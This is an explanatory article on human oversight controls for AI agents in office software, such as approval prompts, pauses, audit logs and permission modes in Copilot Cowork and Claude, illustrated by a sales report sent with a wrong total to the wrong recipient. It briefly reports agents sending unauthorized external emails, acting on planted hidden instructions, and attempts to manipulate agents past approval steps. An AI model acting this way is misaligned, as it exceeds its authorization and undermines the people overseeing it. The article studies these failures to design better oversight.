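# Human review and intervention controls for AI agents in office software

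## AI agents in office software and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions in software to reach a goal a person has set. In office software, these are actions such as opening files, writing formulas, editing documents, sending email and moving meetings. Earlier office assistants produced one thing per request, such as a draft reply or a summary, and left the rest of the job to the person. When Microsoft launched its agent Copilot Cowork in March 2026, Techzine gave the example of a monthly budget review, which normally requires moving back and forth between spreadsheets, emails and documents, but which a user could now hand over entirely to the agent.

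People who ask an AI agent for a draft read it before using it, but when they hand over a whole job, such as a budget review, they see the result after the agent has made dozens of choices. Some of those choices may already have reached other people by email. Software makers have therefore added controls that let a person review the agent's work along the way, redirect it or stop it.

### From request to result

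An agent is built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. A program called the harness turns some of that text into actions. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the basic cycle, in which the model receives a view of the current state, retrieves relevant stored information, plans, acts, observes the result and revises the plan. To act, the model usually calls a tool. It writes a structured request, such as "read this file" or "send this message to these addresses", and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on steps, cost or time.

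Some agents have no such direct connection to a program. A *computer-use agent* reads the screen, clicks and types, as a person would. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*. Clicks and keystrokes work in almost any program, but a small error in position or timing can make the agent click the wrong button. Higher-level commands are easier to log, but a single one can do more damage. They can also be easier to review, since anyone can understand a request to send a message to five named addresses, while a click at a certain point on the screen means little without a screenshot.

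These tasks can take a long time. TechRadar reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, and that the average task took roughly 40 minutes in OpenAI's simulations. At that score, the work still needs checking, but few people will watch a task of that length from start to finish.

### A monthly sales report with two errors

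Suppose a sales director asks an agent to compile the November sales report from a workbook, write a one-page summary and email it to the four regional managers. The workbook has one row per order, with columns for region, amount and status, and some orders are marked "Refunded". The agent reads the workbook, drafts a plan, writes regional totals into a new sheet, summarizes them, looks up the managers' addresses and sends the email.

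The agent makes two errors. It totals the northern region's orders with the formula `=SUMIFS(Amount, Region, "North")`, which includes refunded orders. Adding the condition `Status, "<>Refunded"` would exclude them and lower the total from $620,000 to the correct $589,000. The agent also sends the sales figures to the wrong person. The contact list has two people named Dana Reyes, the manager of the western region and a buyer at a customer firm, and the agent picks the buyer. As a result, a customer receives the company's sales figures and the western manager doesn't.

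The director can step in at several points. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found four forms of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing afterwards. The study covers only software developers, but the sequence fits the sales report well enough.

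Before the work starts, the director can set a limit, such as barring the agent from writing to addresses outside the company. The next control is *plan approval*, in which a person reviews the agent's intended steps before it carries out any of them. The plan here might be to total the November orders by region, write a summary, and email it to the regional managers. None of these steps is wrong, but an alert director might notice that the plan leaves out refunds and add an instruction, which would prevent the first error.

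While working, the agent may reach a *checkpoint*, a point in a task where it pauses or reports so that a person can review the work. The most common kind is the *approval prompt*, a request for permission that the person must answer before the agent takes a particular action. The director can also step in without being asked by using an *interruption control*, a means of pausing, redirecting, taking over from or stopping a running agent. To take over, the director does a step by hand, such as filling in the addresses, and then lets the agent continue.

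After the agent finishes its work, the user can review the *trace*, a record of the agent's steps that often includes explanations and screenshots. The *audit log* stores the agent's actions for administrators and later investigation, so its reader is usually someone other than the user and has a reason to suspect a problem. Undo differs from the other controls because it repairs an error that somebody has already found.

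| Control | Refund formula | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on outside addresses, set in advance | No effect | Blocks the email |
| Plan approval | Only if the plan states how it treats refunds, or the director notices the gap | Only if the plan lists addresses |
| Approval prompt before the agent writes to the workbook | Yes, if the prompt shows the formula and the director can read it | No |
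| Approval prompt before the email goes out | Hardly; the message contains a plausible total | Yes, if the prompt shows full addresses |
| Watching and interrupting | Only while the formula is in view | Only between the address lookup and the sending |
| Taking over the email step | No | Yes; the director chooses the addresses |
| Reading the trace afterwards | Yes, if it records the formula | Yes, but too late to stop the email |
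| Undo | Restores the old cells once someone knows | Does not bring the email back |
| Audit log | Seldom; an entry that the agent edited the workbook gives no hint of a fault | Yes, for an investigator who checks the addresses |

If an agent asks for approval only before it sends a report, the director reviewing it has a fair chance of catching a wrong address but almost no chance of catching a wrong total, because by then the total looks like any other number in a well-written paragraph. It would help if the agent also asked when it wrote a formula, but a realistic report contains many formulas, and checking each one would use up much of the time the agent saves.

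### Who decides that the agent must pause

Two approval prompts with the same preview and buttons can differ in what causes the pause. In *software-enforced approval*, the program around the model imposes the pause, and the model cannot skip it. In *model-initiated approval*, the pause happens only if the model requests it, either unprompted or by following an instruction.

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas written instructions shape what the model tries to do without changing what the program allows. The documentation also warns that a rule about a command covers the form the model usually writes and can miss the same program called in another way. Similarly, an office rule that blocks every outgoing email would not stop an agent from sharing a workbook by link.

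For the model-initiated kind, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must pause for the user's approval, for example before sending certain communications. OpenAI trained the model to follow the policy, then tested it on deliberately tricky tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorized external communication was 1.7% without the policy and 1.4% with it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 12.9% and 8.4%. Because the tasks were adversarial, these figures do not estimate everyday error rates, but they do show that the protection depends heavily on which model is running and that some unauthorized messages still went out under the policy.

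An instruction to ask before emailing anyone outside the company can also fail when two people are named Dana Reyes. If the model mistakes the buyer for the western manager, it will treat the email as internal and have no reason to ask. A program that checks the address itself, or that stops every email, does not depend on the model identifying the right Dana Reyes.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which provides for both fixed checkpoints and review requests that arise during the work, cautions that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. The decline in attention as a person answers many prompts is usually called *approval fatigue*. One compromise that Zhou and colleagues describe is the escalation trigger, which lets the agent run freely until a specific risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, halts it. How well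 this works depends on the signals, since a program can easily detect an email to an outside address but would struggle to detect a formula that doesn't match what the director means by "sales".

### Why office work is hard to check

Programmers can often run a test that passes or fails, but there is no such test for a sales report. Whoever checks the report has to know that "sales" means sales net of refunds, and the director who requested it may never have said so because everyone in the department takes it for granted. In three user studies of a computer-use agent, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that built-in assumptions were among the difficulties in verifying an agent's work, along with subjective and changing standards of correctness. Even an accurate trace of every step doesn't solve this problem, because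 it would list the formula but the reader would still have to notice that the formula doesn't subtract refunds.

An agent's work is harder to check in a spreadsheet because a cell displays a result, such as 620,000, and shows the formula behind it only when someone selects the cell. Partly for this reason, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that works step by step. Their paper, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, points out that in a coding project the running application is separate from the code that produced it, while in a spreadsheet the calculation and the product are the same object. The agent's decisions go straight into cells that the user owns and must answer for, and later results build on them. If a missing condition makes the northern total too high, the growth rate that depends on it is also too high, and the summary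 may perhaps be wrong to name the North as the best region. A director who sees only the finished page has to work backwards from the summary to find the missing condition.

The same problem develops more slowly in written documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated long chains of editing tasks in 52 professional domains with 19 models. By the end, the best models of the time, since superseded, had corrupted an average of 25% of document content. The errors were sparse but severe, and they built up without warning. This pattern matters more here than the percentage, which newer models may well have lowered, because a reader who spot-checks a few paragraphs will mostly see sound ones.

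Email is hard for a different reason. A wrong address is easy to see, but someone has to catch it before the message is sent. The director can usually restore an earlier version of a workbook a week later with little harm done. A sent email is harder to undo, because recall features work at best within certain mail systems, and the sender cannot retrieve a copy from a customer's server. Even a successful recall does not help if the buyer has already read the figures. Only a control that acts before sending can prevent the harm from a wrong recipient, and later controls can only limit or explain the damage.

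### Available, used, effective

A product can have an approval prompt without a person checking the agent's work. Whether a control is available, whether people use it, and whether using it catches errors are three separate questions.

Product documentation can show whether a control exists. For example, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users to verify recipients and content before they approve an action. This shows that the approval prompt exists and how Microsoft hopes people will use it, but not whether they use it that way.

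The second question needs evidence about behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several of the software practitioners interviewed said they do not always closely read the reasoning an agent shows them, because there is too much of it or because reading it takes too much time or attention. Usage records also don't show whether a person checked an action before approving it. A director who clicks "Send" without looking at the address line is still recorded as having used the approval prompt.

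The third question involves two measures that are easy to confuse. The *approval rate* is the share of all approval prompts that people accept. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or harmful actions that a reviewer notices and blocks or corrects. Suppose two directors each answer 100 prompts, four of which are for wrong actions. The first director refuses exactly those four, while the second approves them and refuses four harmless actions instead. Both have an approval rate of 96%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero.

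A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most of what a good agent proposes should be approved. The sign of failed review is *overreliance*, which means accepting an agent's work when it is wrong. Sabouri and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that people tend to accept an AI system's output when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. To measure overreliance, a researcher has to know which actions were wrong. This is simple in an experiment, because the researcher can plant the errors. But a company's usage records show only that someone clicked "Send", not whether the message was addressed to the right Dana Reyes.

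## Approvals, stop controls and logs in current office products

The product and its settings determine whether a "Send" button appears and what the director sees before clicking it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which works across Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel and PowerPoint, is convenient for following the sales report because Microsoft documents its controls button by button. Microsoft made Cowork generally available on 16 June (*Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, 2026).

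### The sales report in Copilot Cowork

When the director submits the request, Cowork plans the steps and starts on them. Microsoft's *Application card*, a description of the product's design, testing and limits, lists five stages between instruction and result, none of which is approval of the plan. A director who wants to see the plan first has to ask for it in the request.

While the agent works, the conversation shows short updates such as "Searching OneDrive". A side panel shows a progress bar, a log of steps, and the input and output files. According to Microsoft's user guide, some background operations, such as running scripts, are not shown as steps, to keep the conversation focused on results. If the agent computes the sales report's regional totals with a script instead of Excel formulas, the director may never see the step where the refund condition is missing.

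Cowork sometimes pauses and displays a question with a set of answers. A question such as "Should refunded orders count as sales?" would take the director a few seconds to answer and would prevent the first error. But the question appears only if the model detects that the request is ambiguous, and the director can press "Skip", after which Cowork continues with the information it already has.

Cowork asks for approval before actions such as sending an email. The approval button is labeled with the action, such as "Send", instead of a general "OK". Prompts for medium- and high-risk actions also carry a risk label. For an email, a Teams message or a meeting, the prompt shows a preview of the content, while for some other actions it only summarizes what Cowork intends to do. A "Show parameters" link opens the technical details.

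The user guide doesn't specify whether the preview shows full addresses or only names, and a name alone wouldn't distinguish between two people named Dana Reyes. The error in the refund formula is harder to catch. Microsoft's getting-started guide, updated in August 2026, lists writing files among the actions that need permission, so the director may well get a prompt before the agent changes the workbook. But if the prompt summarizes the change as something like "add a sheet with regional totals", the director could reasonably approve it, and the error would end up in the workbook.

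The director can respond to a prompt in four ways, and the choice matters more if the agent sends the report as four emails instead of one.

| Response | What Cowork does | With four separate emails |
|---|---|---|
| Send | Takes this one action | The director gets a prompt for each email |
| Don't ask again | Takes the action and skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation | Approving the first email probably releases the other three unseen |
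| Approve All | Takes all the actions that are waiting for approval | One click releases all four, including the one to the buyer |
| Cancel | Skips this action and continues with the rest of the request | The other three emails can still go out |

The effect of "Don't ask again" depends on what counts as similar, which Microsoft's user guide doesn't define. The side panel lists the permissions granted this way, and they expire when the conversation ends. In the application card, Microsoft presents this limit as a way to contain the damage from a permission given by mistake. The limit keeps the November approval from carrying over into an unrelated task next week, but it gives no protection within the sales report task, because all four emails, including the one with the wrong address, belong to the same conversation.

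### "Each action" or "sensitive actions"

Microsoft is inconsistent about how often users get these prompts. Its *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026), dated 8 September, says "You approve each action before it happens." The user guide, the application card and *Copilot Cowork common questions* all say that only sensitive actions need approval. The narrower wording must be the accurate one, because Microsoft also describes scripts that run without a visible step and a menu option that turns prompts off. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), written for security staff in July about agents in general, says that agents use tools in sequences "while no single human explicitly approves each step".

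It is less clear which actions count as sensitive. The user guide gives emails and Teams messages as examples, and the application card adds scheduling meetings and modifying files. The getting-started guide has the longest list, which includes payments, submitting personal information to outside websites, and changes to accounts. None of these lists includes searching or reading, which is sensible, since a prompt for every file the agent opened would make the product very hard to use. They also omit deleting an email, although the overview says Cowork can do this. Cowork cannot delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint. Some of this may have changed, as Microsoft announced new Cowork features on 17 November 2026, after all of these pages were written.

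Microsoft calls the approval system Cowork's primary safety mechanism. The application card describes it separately from the written instructions that guide the model, which suggests that software enforces approval, though Microsoft doesn't say so explicitly. Microsoft also tested whether an attacker could manipulate Cowork into acting without proper approval, so it apparently considers this a possible failure. In the card, Microsoft states that no irreversible action happens without explicit consent. This is true only loosely, because a user who has chosen "Don't ask again" has consented to emails that the agent hasn't written yet.

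### Stopping and redirecting a running task

Cowork has a soft pause, which lets the agent finish its current step, and a hard pause, which takes effect immediately, even in the middle of a step. Microsoft recommends the soft pause for reviewing intermediate results. After either pause, the user can resume the task from where it stopped. A separate "Cancel" control ends the current work. The approval prompt also has a "Cancel" button, but it skips only one action. A director who notices that an email is addressed to the wrong Dana Reyes and presses "Cancel" in the prompt therefore blocks that email but leaves the agent running.

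A user can also redirect the agent by typing a new message while it works. Cowork queues these messages, handles them in order, and adjusts its approach if one changes the task. This suits an instruction such as "leave out refunded orders" while the agent is still reading the workbook. It is a poor way to stop an email that is about to go out, because the message may have to wait in the queue.

According to *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's running record of new Cowork features, Cowork tasks run in the cloud and continue after the user closes the laptop (ilyagrebnov, 2026). Browser tasks, however, run in Microsoft Edge on the user's computer, which has to stay awake until they finish. During these tasks, the user may be able to watch the agent click and type, and can take control when the task calls for it. Cowork hands the browser back to the user when it reaches a sign-in step it can't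 complete.

### Tasks that start without the user

When a director schedules a monthly sales report in Cowork, they can run it immediately, so that they can watch and approve the actions, or wait for the first scheduled date. According to the getting-started guide, Cowork may also collect the necessary approvals during setup so that later runs can go ahead unattended.

An approval given during setup covers a kind of action rather than a finished draft. In November the director could approve sending a report to the regional managers in December, but couldn't check the December figures or email because they wouldn't exist yet. If the agent picks the right Dana Reyes in the first run and the buyer in the second, the earlier approval may cover both. Running the task once under supervision catches errors that would recur every month, such as a mistake in the refund formula, provided the director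 checks the formula. It is much less effective at catching errors that depend on what the agent finds in each run.

Other tasks start in response to an event, such as an email from a certain customer or a mention in a Teams channel. For these, ilyagrebnov says Cowork prepares a draft and waits for approval by default, and the user decides how much freedom it has for each trigger. This default is more cautious than collecting approvals in advance. The added caution is probably necessary because a message from outside the company can start such a task, and Microsoft warns elsewhere that content may contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent.

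### Two ways to require a person in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for organizations to build their own agents. The person who builds an agent, called the maker, decides when it should involve a human. Microsoft has described two controls for this, one that the model initiates and one that software enforces.

In Copilot Studio's computer-use tool, the model itself can ask for human review. A company might use the tool to pull orders out of an old sales system that has no other connection. The tool has been generally available since May 2026, according to the Copilot Studio news listed in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. When the agent needs confirmation or more information, it can email a review request through Outlook. The reviewer types the missing information, or "Yes" or "No". If nobody answers, the task stays paused until a deadline given in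 the email, then stops.

The weakness is that the agent may not send the request at all. Microsoft attributes the requests to "probabilistic AI model behavior" in its preview documentation for the feature. They may fail to appear when a person would want a pause, or appear when nobody needs one, and Microsoft tells customers not to rely on them as a "safety fail-safe". The requests also usually go to the agent's maker, who knows how the agent works but may not know that the sales department leaves out refunds.

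The software-enforced control is a switch that the maker sets for each tool an agent can use. When the switch is on for the email tool, the software pauses every attempt to send an email and requests approval, regardless of the agent's instructions. The person can approve once, approve for the rest of the session, or deny. In a roadmap entry of 1 September, Microsoft (2026) describes the control as a deterministic guardrail for operations such as sending emails and processing payments. Microsoft writes that Copilot Studio "now" lets makers do this, but lists the status as "In development", with general availability planned for that month. The entry therefore shows that the control was announced but does not confirm its release.

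If the switch works as described, it would have held the email to the buyer until someone approved it. But the maker has to turn it on for the right tools, and a user who approves for the whole session removes the pause until the session ends.

### Claude's three permission modes

Anthropic gives users of its Claude models a setting that applies to the whole task. Microsoft built Copilot Cowork with the technology behind Anthropic's own office agent, Claude Cowork, but the two have different controls. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers the browser extension, whose side panel runs, or will soon run, as a Claude Cowork session on most paid plans. The extension and the Claude desktop program have the same menu for the task setting.

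In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. The older version of the side panel also had plan approval, in which Claude listed the websites it meant to use and its approach, and the user could approve the plan or ask for changes. The Cowork version has dropped this step. Claude may ask a question or two before it begins, but the user decides on each action without first seeing an overall plan.

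In the automatic mode, Claude keeps working and checks each action itself for signs of danger, such as data leaving the company or hidden instructions on a web page. It blocks actions it judges unsafe, then looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. Anthropic says it tested the check with outside security experts but cautions that no defense is perfect. The third mode skips both approvals and the automatic check, and Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task.

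The Cowork side panel defaults to automatic mode, in which a model reviews each action and the user sees a prompt only when that review or one of a few fixed rules requires it. In every mode, the fixed rules require Claude to get explicit permission before changing permission settings, granting authorizations or entering potentially sensitive information into a website. These rules don't cover sending email. For messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic recommends following the work closely or switching to manual mode.

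In the sales report example, the default setting doesn't guarantee that the director will see the address line. The automatic check might stop the email to the buyer, since sending sales figures to another company resembles a data leak. Or it might let the email through, because the director did ask for a report to be sent to Dana Reyes. The refund formula isn't the kind of danger the check looks for. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the check misses problems compared with a tired person clicking through prompts, and the guide gives no figures for either.

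Anthropic also forbids Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails and files, even with the user's permission, while Microsoft lets Copilot complete purchases once the user approves. A ban is less convenient for the user but doesn't rely on anyone reading a prompt. Administrators on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can also restrict it to approved websites or block particular ones, and a user's permissions don't override a block.

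### What the audit log holds, and under whose name

Records from Microsoft's products go to Purview, the software that compliance and security staff use to keep and search company data. According to ilyagrebnov, Purview logs interactions with Cowork, and the company can retain and search the prompts, the responses and the files that Cowork produces. If the buyer asks about the sales figures, an investigator should therefore be able to find the director's request, the agent's reply and the workbook. That description doesn't mention approvals, though the release record also describes Cowork's actions as auditable.

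Access to these records varies by role and product. In Copilot Studio's computer-use preview, only the maker can see the detailed activity log, while a reviewer's typed answers may be stored in Purview or in the company's business database, where authorized colleagues can read them. Copilot takes screenshots during browser tasks, and Microsoft keeps them for a limited time, but other tasks, such as adding a formula to a spreadsheet, produce none. Records for non-Microsoft agents are newer. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) reported in June that Purview would start generating logs of agent activity, in preview, as part of an update aimed largely at coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

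The log also needs to distinguish the director's actions from the agent's. Cowork complicates this because it works through the director's account. It can open whatever the director can, and ilyagrebnov describes event-driven tasks as running "as you", so the buyer sees the email as coming from the director.

Behind the scenes, a program that wants to use Outlook or SharePoint presents an access token, a kind of digital pass. In its documentation on agent identities, Microsoft distinguishes three cases:

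- An agent acting for a user presents a token that represents the user and also identifies the agent.
- An autonomous agent presents a token in its own name.
- An agent with a user account of its own appears under that account.

Cowork's behavior fits the first case, so the information needed to tell the two apart is available when the agent gains access. An investigator can use that information if the log entry includes it.

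Agents that employees install themselves are harder to trace because they may work through the employee's own sign-in without the company knowing they exist. In October 2026, Microsoft announced that it was extending its agent identities to these local agents, including unknown ones that its security sensors discover. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026), the purpose is to let organizations distinguish a person's actions from those an agent takes on the person's behalf.

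Even perfect attribution does not show how an action was approved. If an email is marked as the agent's work, the director may have read and approved it, it may have gone out under "Don't ask again", or the director may have approved it during setup weeks before. These cases call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires a record of the approval as well as the sender. In all three, Microsoft's terms make users responsible for the actions Copilot takes on their behalf.

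### Narrowing an agent's access during a task

The approval prompts described so far all ask a person to judge an action. In October 2026 Microsoft announced controls that change what the agent can do, without necessarily asking anyone. The reason, according to Microsoft vice president Nadim Abdo, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, is that a model shouldn't be its own security authority. The controls have to sit outside the model, where it cannot bypass them.

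Help Net Security describes three connected features. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the access that an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it, and never more than its user has. Dynamic Agent Risk continuously assesses the agent using the data it can reach, signals from the company's networks and devices, and signs that it is drifting from what the user or the organization intended. When the risk rises, Dynamic Conditional Access can respond in steps. It can let the agent keep reading but stop it from writing, cut off some of its data or network connections, or require approval from a verified person. At the highest levels, it can isolate or stop the agent, while the employee's own access stays the same.

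In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses comes across suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its task. The system removes the agent's permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them. If the risk keeps rising, the system isolates or stops the agent. This resembles the escalation trigger that Zhou and colleagues describe, except that the agent can lose part of its access and keep working with the rest.

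In the sales report example, the controls would help most if someone had planted an instruction in the workbook, such as a note in an order row telling the agent to forward the customer list. Trying to forward the list would fall outside the task, and the agent could lose its ability to send anything. The two accidental errors are less likely to trigger the controls. The director asked for a total in a new sheet, so writing one looks like part of the task whether or not it accounts for refunds. Emailing a contact named Dana Reyes also looks like part of the task, unless the company's policy treats sending sales figures to an outside address as a risk in itself. The system may also remove the agent's write access by mistake partway through the task, leaving a half-finished workbook that someone has to notice.

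On 17 November, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described Dynamic Permissions as a preview, and Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends just-in-time access to AI agents. Companies already use just-in-time access to give administrators powerful permissions only for as long as they need them. Ordinary offices will have to use these restrictions for a while before anyone can tell how well they work there.

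### Tests of the agent and instructions to the user

Microsoft's application card also describes how the company tested Cowork. One measure, action accuracy, assesses whether the agent uses the correct recipients, dates and file names. In other tests, Microsoft tried to manipulate the agent into emailing unintended people or bypassing the approval step. The card gives no scores for these tests, so readers can't tell how often Cowork chose a wrong recipient.

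Scores would still describe only the agent. Microsoft's documentation contains instructions for the person at the prompt but no data on what that person does. The instructions show how much Microsoft relies on the user's attention. A study of directors would be needed to find out whether they read the address line before they press "Send".

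## Theoretical arguments about when approval helps

Even without a study of sales directors, we can use a short formula with a few quantities to calculate how carefully a director would have to read for a "Send" prompt to be worth showing.

### The expected gain from one prompt

An action can either go ahead at once or wait for a person to approve it. Waiting helps when the action is harmful and the reviewer catches it. It takes up the reviewer's time in every case, and it has a further cost when the reviewer refuses an action that was fine. The expected gain from the prompt is therefore:

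`p·d·L − r − (1 − p)·f·k`

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes through, and *r* is the cost of reviewing. The last term covers mistaken refusals, where *f* is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action and *k* is the cost of that refusal.

Suppose the director's agent wants to email the sales summary to 40 people. The figures below are invented to show how the formula works.

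| Prompt | p | d | L | r | f | k | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to 40 people, attentive reviewer | 0.02 | 0.6 | $2,000 | $1 | 0.05 | $5 | $22.76 |
| Same email, inattentive reviewer | 0.02 | 0.1 | $2,000 | $1 | 0.05 | $5 | $2.76 |
| Reversible formatting change | 0.02 | 0.6 | $5 | $1 | 0.05 | $5 | −$1.19 |

For the attentive reviewer, the first term is 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $24. Subtracting $1 for the review and about $0.25 for mistaken refusals leaves $22.76. The email prompt would break even at a catch rate of about 3%, so it is worthwhile even with a poor reviewer. The formatting prompt would lose money even if the reviewer caught every error.

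A prompt can also be worthwhile when the reviewer makes more mistakes than the agent. Of 1,000 such emails, 20 would be harmful. The attentive reviewer would stop 12 of them, miss 8, and wrongly refuse 49 good ones, making 57 mistakes compared with 20 without review. The prompt is still worthwhile because a harmful email does 400 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a paper on when an automated classifier should hand a case to a person, proves that doing so raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the classifier on the cases handed over. As agents improve, fewer reviewers will be more accurate than the agent, and the case for prompts will depend increasingly on actions where a miss does far more damage than a needless refusal.

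A review takes up the reviewer's time and also delays everything else waiting for the same person. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay, which raises the level of risk at which a review is worthwhile. The catch rate depends on how much effort the reviewer spends. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI-written drafts. The experiment counted a full check of nine lookups as 27 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewers caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. Although these reviewers were AI, a director faces a similar choice between glancing at an address line and checking each name against the contact list.

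*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) explains why putting approval prompts wherever the agent is most likely to be wrong can waste a reviewer's limited time. A prompt's value also depends on how severe the error is, how readily the reviewer can fix it and how much effort checking takes. Suppose the agent gets the refund formula wrong in 10% of reports, but the prompt describes the change so vaguely that the director catches only 5% of these errors. The agent picks a wrong address in 2% of reports, and the director catches 60% of those errors. In 1,000 reports, the director would catch 5 errors with the formula prompt and 12 with the address prompt, although wrong formulas are five times as common. Showing the formula in the prompt might help more than adding another prompt.

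### Why extra prompts can lower the catch rate

The formula treats each prompt independently, but the same person may have to answer all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when that person tires. A program scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%.

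With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, so the percentages don't predict how real reviewers would perform. However, the catch rate did fall over a session in an experiment that planted dangerous requests among approval prompts. The simulation mainly shows that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking for approval of only some, even when safety is the only goal.

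Suppose, using the invented figures, that the agent asks about 30 formatting changes before it asks about the email, and that by then the director's catch rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. The formatting prompts lose about $36 themselves. They also reduce the value of the email prompt by $20, which the designer would miss by evaluating each formatting prompt separately.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that user review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. The "Don't ask again" option in Copilot Cowork also lets users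 turn off prompts, though on a smaller scale, and the catch rate for the skipped actions is then zero.

A rising approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code written by agents approved 27.9% of it in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, but the increase could also mean that the code had improved.

### How errors accumulate over a long task

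An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 74% chance of completing 30 steps without an error. At 90% per step, the chance of completing even ten steps without an error is about 35%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs its own. An agent that notices a failed formula and rewrites it will do better. One that misunderstands "sales" at the start may repeat the mistake for every region, so its errors are not independent.

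When a user checks an agent's work matters because later steps build on earlier ones. If step 3 is wrong, the agent has to redo 28 steps if the user first checks after step 30, but only three if the user checks after step 5. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method for choosing checkpoints. They first watched eight people supervise agents. These people usually looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The method picks the checkpoints that minimize the time spent checking plus the expected time spent finding errors and redoing work.

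The researchers then tested the method with 48 participants and a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the chosen checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.5%. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks added 4.5% to it when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because participants had fewer steps to review.

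These results measure time on tasks where an answer was clearly right or wrong. They don't show that people catch more errors in work that calls for judgement. In the earlier sessions, the eight participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings, where the agent might have picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which wasn't obviously a mistake. What counts as a mistake in a sales report can be similarly unclear.

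A check can also come too late for anyone to use the correction. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested automated checks on numbers passed along a chain of four agents. A check after the last agent improved the result by only 2.3 percentage points over no check, since no later agent could act on what it found. Checks after every handoff intercepted errors from the second stage onward. In about a third of the cases they caught, however, the wrong number was removed but the next agent failed to carry the correction forward. A director who tells the agent to leave out refunds should therefore still look at the new total.

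This build-up of errors can justify some review even when reviewing an action costs more than the harm expected from leaving it unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which that expected harm is a third of the cost of review. The best policy is to review nothing if errors don't spread, but in the worked example it is to review about a fifth of actions if errors spread through later ones. The share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread.

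In the sales report, all of this favors settling the refund question before the agent calculates anything. The prompt before the email is still necessary, because an early check can't catch a wrong recipient that the agent picks near the end.

### When an interruption comes too late

Reviewers can take their time over an approval prompt, but not over an interruption. Stopping the agent prevents the harm only if:

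`time to notice + time to stop < time until irreversible damage`

To notice a problem, a person has to understand what they see on the screen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with far larger dangers, breaks an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. Suppose the director needs eight seconds to realize that the address belongs to a customer and three more to press pause. If the agent sends the email five seconds after the address appears, the pause comes six seconds too late. Cowork's soft pause wouldn't help if the current step is sending the email.

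In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares this to stopping a train. Rules can't change the physics of braking, but a speed limit or a minimum distance between trains can ensure that a train has enough time to stop. Similarly, an office could hold every outgoing email for a minute, which would have been long enough for the director's interruption to have succeeded.

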